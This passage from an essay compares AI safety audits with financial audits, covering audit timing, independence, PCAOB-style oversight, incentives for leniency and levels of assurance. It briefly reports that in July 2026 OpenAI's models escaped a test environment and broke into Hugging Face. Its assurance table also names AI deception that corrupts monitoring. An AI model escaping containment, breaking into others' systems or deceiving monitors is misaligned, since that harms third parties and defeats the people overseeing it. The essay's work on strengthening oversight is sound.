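An auditor's opinion on internal control applies as of one day a year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. The paper divides safety audits into three levels, whose conclusions go out of date at different rates. Conclusions about a model's behavior go out of date quickly, because the models and the methods of attacking them keep changing. Conclusions about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and those about governance last longest. An opinion on the board's oversight dated 31 December might still be useful in June, but an opinion on a model that the company replaced in March would not be.

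If the developer installed an automatic block in October, an audit of controls as of year-end would also leave out the three missing evaluations. At the pump company, the audit of the financial statements would still cover the spring sales. Safety processes have no equivalent second audit, so nobody would have to examine the spring releases.

Brundage and colleagues would match the audit schedule to the pace of change, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. A certificate would list the model version and settings it depends on, and would lapse if they changed materially. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that evaluators work inside the company continuously, with access similar to that of employees doing similar work, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

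So far such arrangements have been small. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI for six days but could not query the model involved. Anthropic has since given six outside researchers employee-level access, according to Zhang.

Internal auditors could cover the time between outside reviews, and this part of the financial audit model needs the least adaptation. They would report to the board and would already have access to confidential systems. Gomez and colleagues build on work by Schuett, who argued that internal audit could address organizational risks that tests of AI models miss. He also warned that it might be hard to keep auditors independent at a fast-moving company dominated by its founders.

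Publishing the result raises a conflict that financial auditors seldom face, because a precise description of a weak safeguard could help someone exploit it. The opinion can be public, since "the controls were not effective" reveals little to an attacker, but the details are harder to publish safely. Anthropic's chief executive has reserved the right to redact sensitive material from evaluators' reports, though not findings that are merely unfavorable. Krywko quotes two critics who distrust even this limited right in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Charnock and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction matters to the conclusions.

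Another of their suggestions, exit clauses, is much riskier because these could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Readers would then see mostly the reports that developers were willing to have published, and could not tell how many others went unpublished.

### Oversight of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to a government's final approval, examine audits, and withdraw the accreditation of bad auditors. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors disagreed about the three missing evaluations, the standard would need clearer grades.

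The rules on independence need some adjustment. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An AI auditor with four possible clients would need other work to stay below that limit. Expertise is also scarce, since the specialized organizations probably employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation.

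Rules on auditor independence could also transfer directly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm that helped design a safety control should not automatically be trusted to evaluate it. Her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but Congress applied the same reasoning when it barred auditors from designing their clients' financial systems. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to put $1 billion into expanding independent AI assessment, and if some of that money reaches firms that later audit Anthropic, those firms will have a conflict of interest.

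### Whether paid auditors will compete on leniency

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, so the agencies had a financial incentive to be lenient.

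Scholl criticizes a particular plan, in which developers may choose a licensed verifier and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. If audits were mandatory and gave no such protection, a lenient auditor would have less to offer developers. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors would still be under pressure to be lenient.

The best reply to the concern that auditors will be lenient with clients who pay them comes from financial audits, where PCAOB inspections seem to have made auditors stricter. This supports creating an inspector before the market for AI audits grows, but gives little reason to trust audits without one.

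Assigning auditors at random would be a more direct remedy. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve audit methods. But he also says that developers want minimal oversight. If so, competition for their business would mostly reward speed and low prices, and losing it might do little harm. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers or through an industry levy, but do not recommend a model because the evidence is thin. Insurers have a reason to want accurate assessments, but only for losses they would have to cover, which may exclude the largest ones.

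Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who work inside a company would make friends at staff drinks and find it difficult to criticize. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, so keeping them at a distance has a drawback too. Rotating evaluators, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires for lead audit partners, is a reasonable approach if there are enough specialists.

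### Whether audits create false confidence

Even a strict auditor can miss problems, and a clean report may make people less careful. The record of control audits supports this worry, since most companies that restated their financial statements had previously reported effective controls. AI auditors would start with less experience and weaker criteria than control auditors have.

Brundage and colleagues answer that every report should state how much assurance it gives. They define four levels, with very uncertain cost estimates:

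| Level of assurance | Duration | What the auditor relies on | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Mainly direct evidence, including internal records and interviews | Problems outside her samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
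| 3. High | Several years | Access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Verified hardware and tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

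Labels help only if readers know what each level leaves out. One sample conclusion for the second level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". At the invented developer, the auditor could truthfully write this for 21 of the 24 releases. A customer reading it would probably think the company always evaluates its models before release. The first level could also mislead readers, because some professions would not call such limited work an audit.

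The rules on disclaimers in AS 2201 could be useful in AI safety audits because they keep readers from mistaking limited work for an opinion. Under a similar rule, an auditor who had examined one AI release could report any failures she found, but could not present a clean result as a conclusion about the company.

Audit reports create false confidence mainly when they are favorable. If the auditor reports publicly that three releases lacked an evaluation and that one of them was a more capable model, the board and customers can act on that information even if she missed other failures. A regulator could therefore require developers to respond to unfavorable findings without treating a favorable report as permission to release a model.
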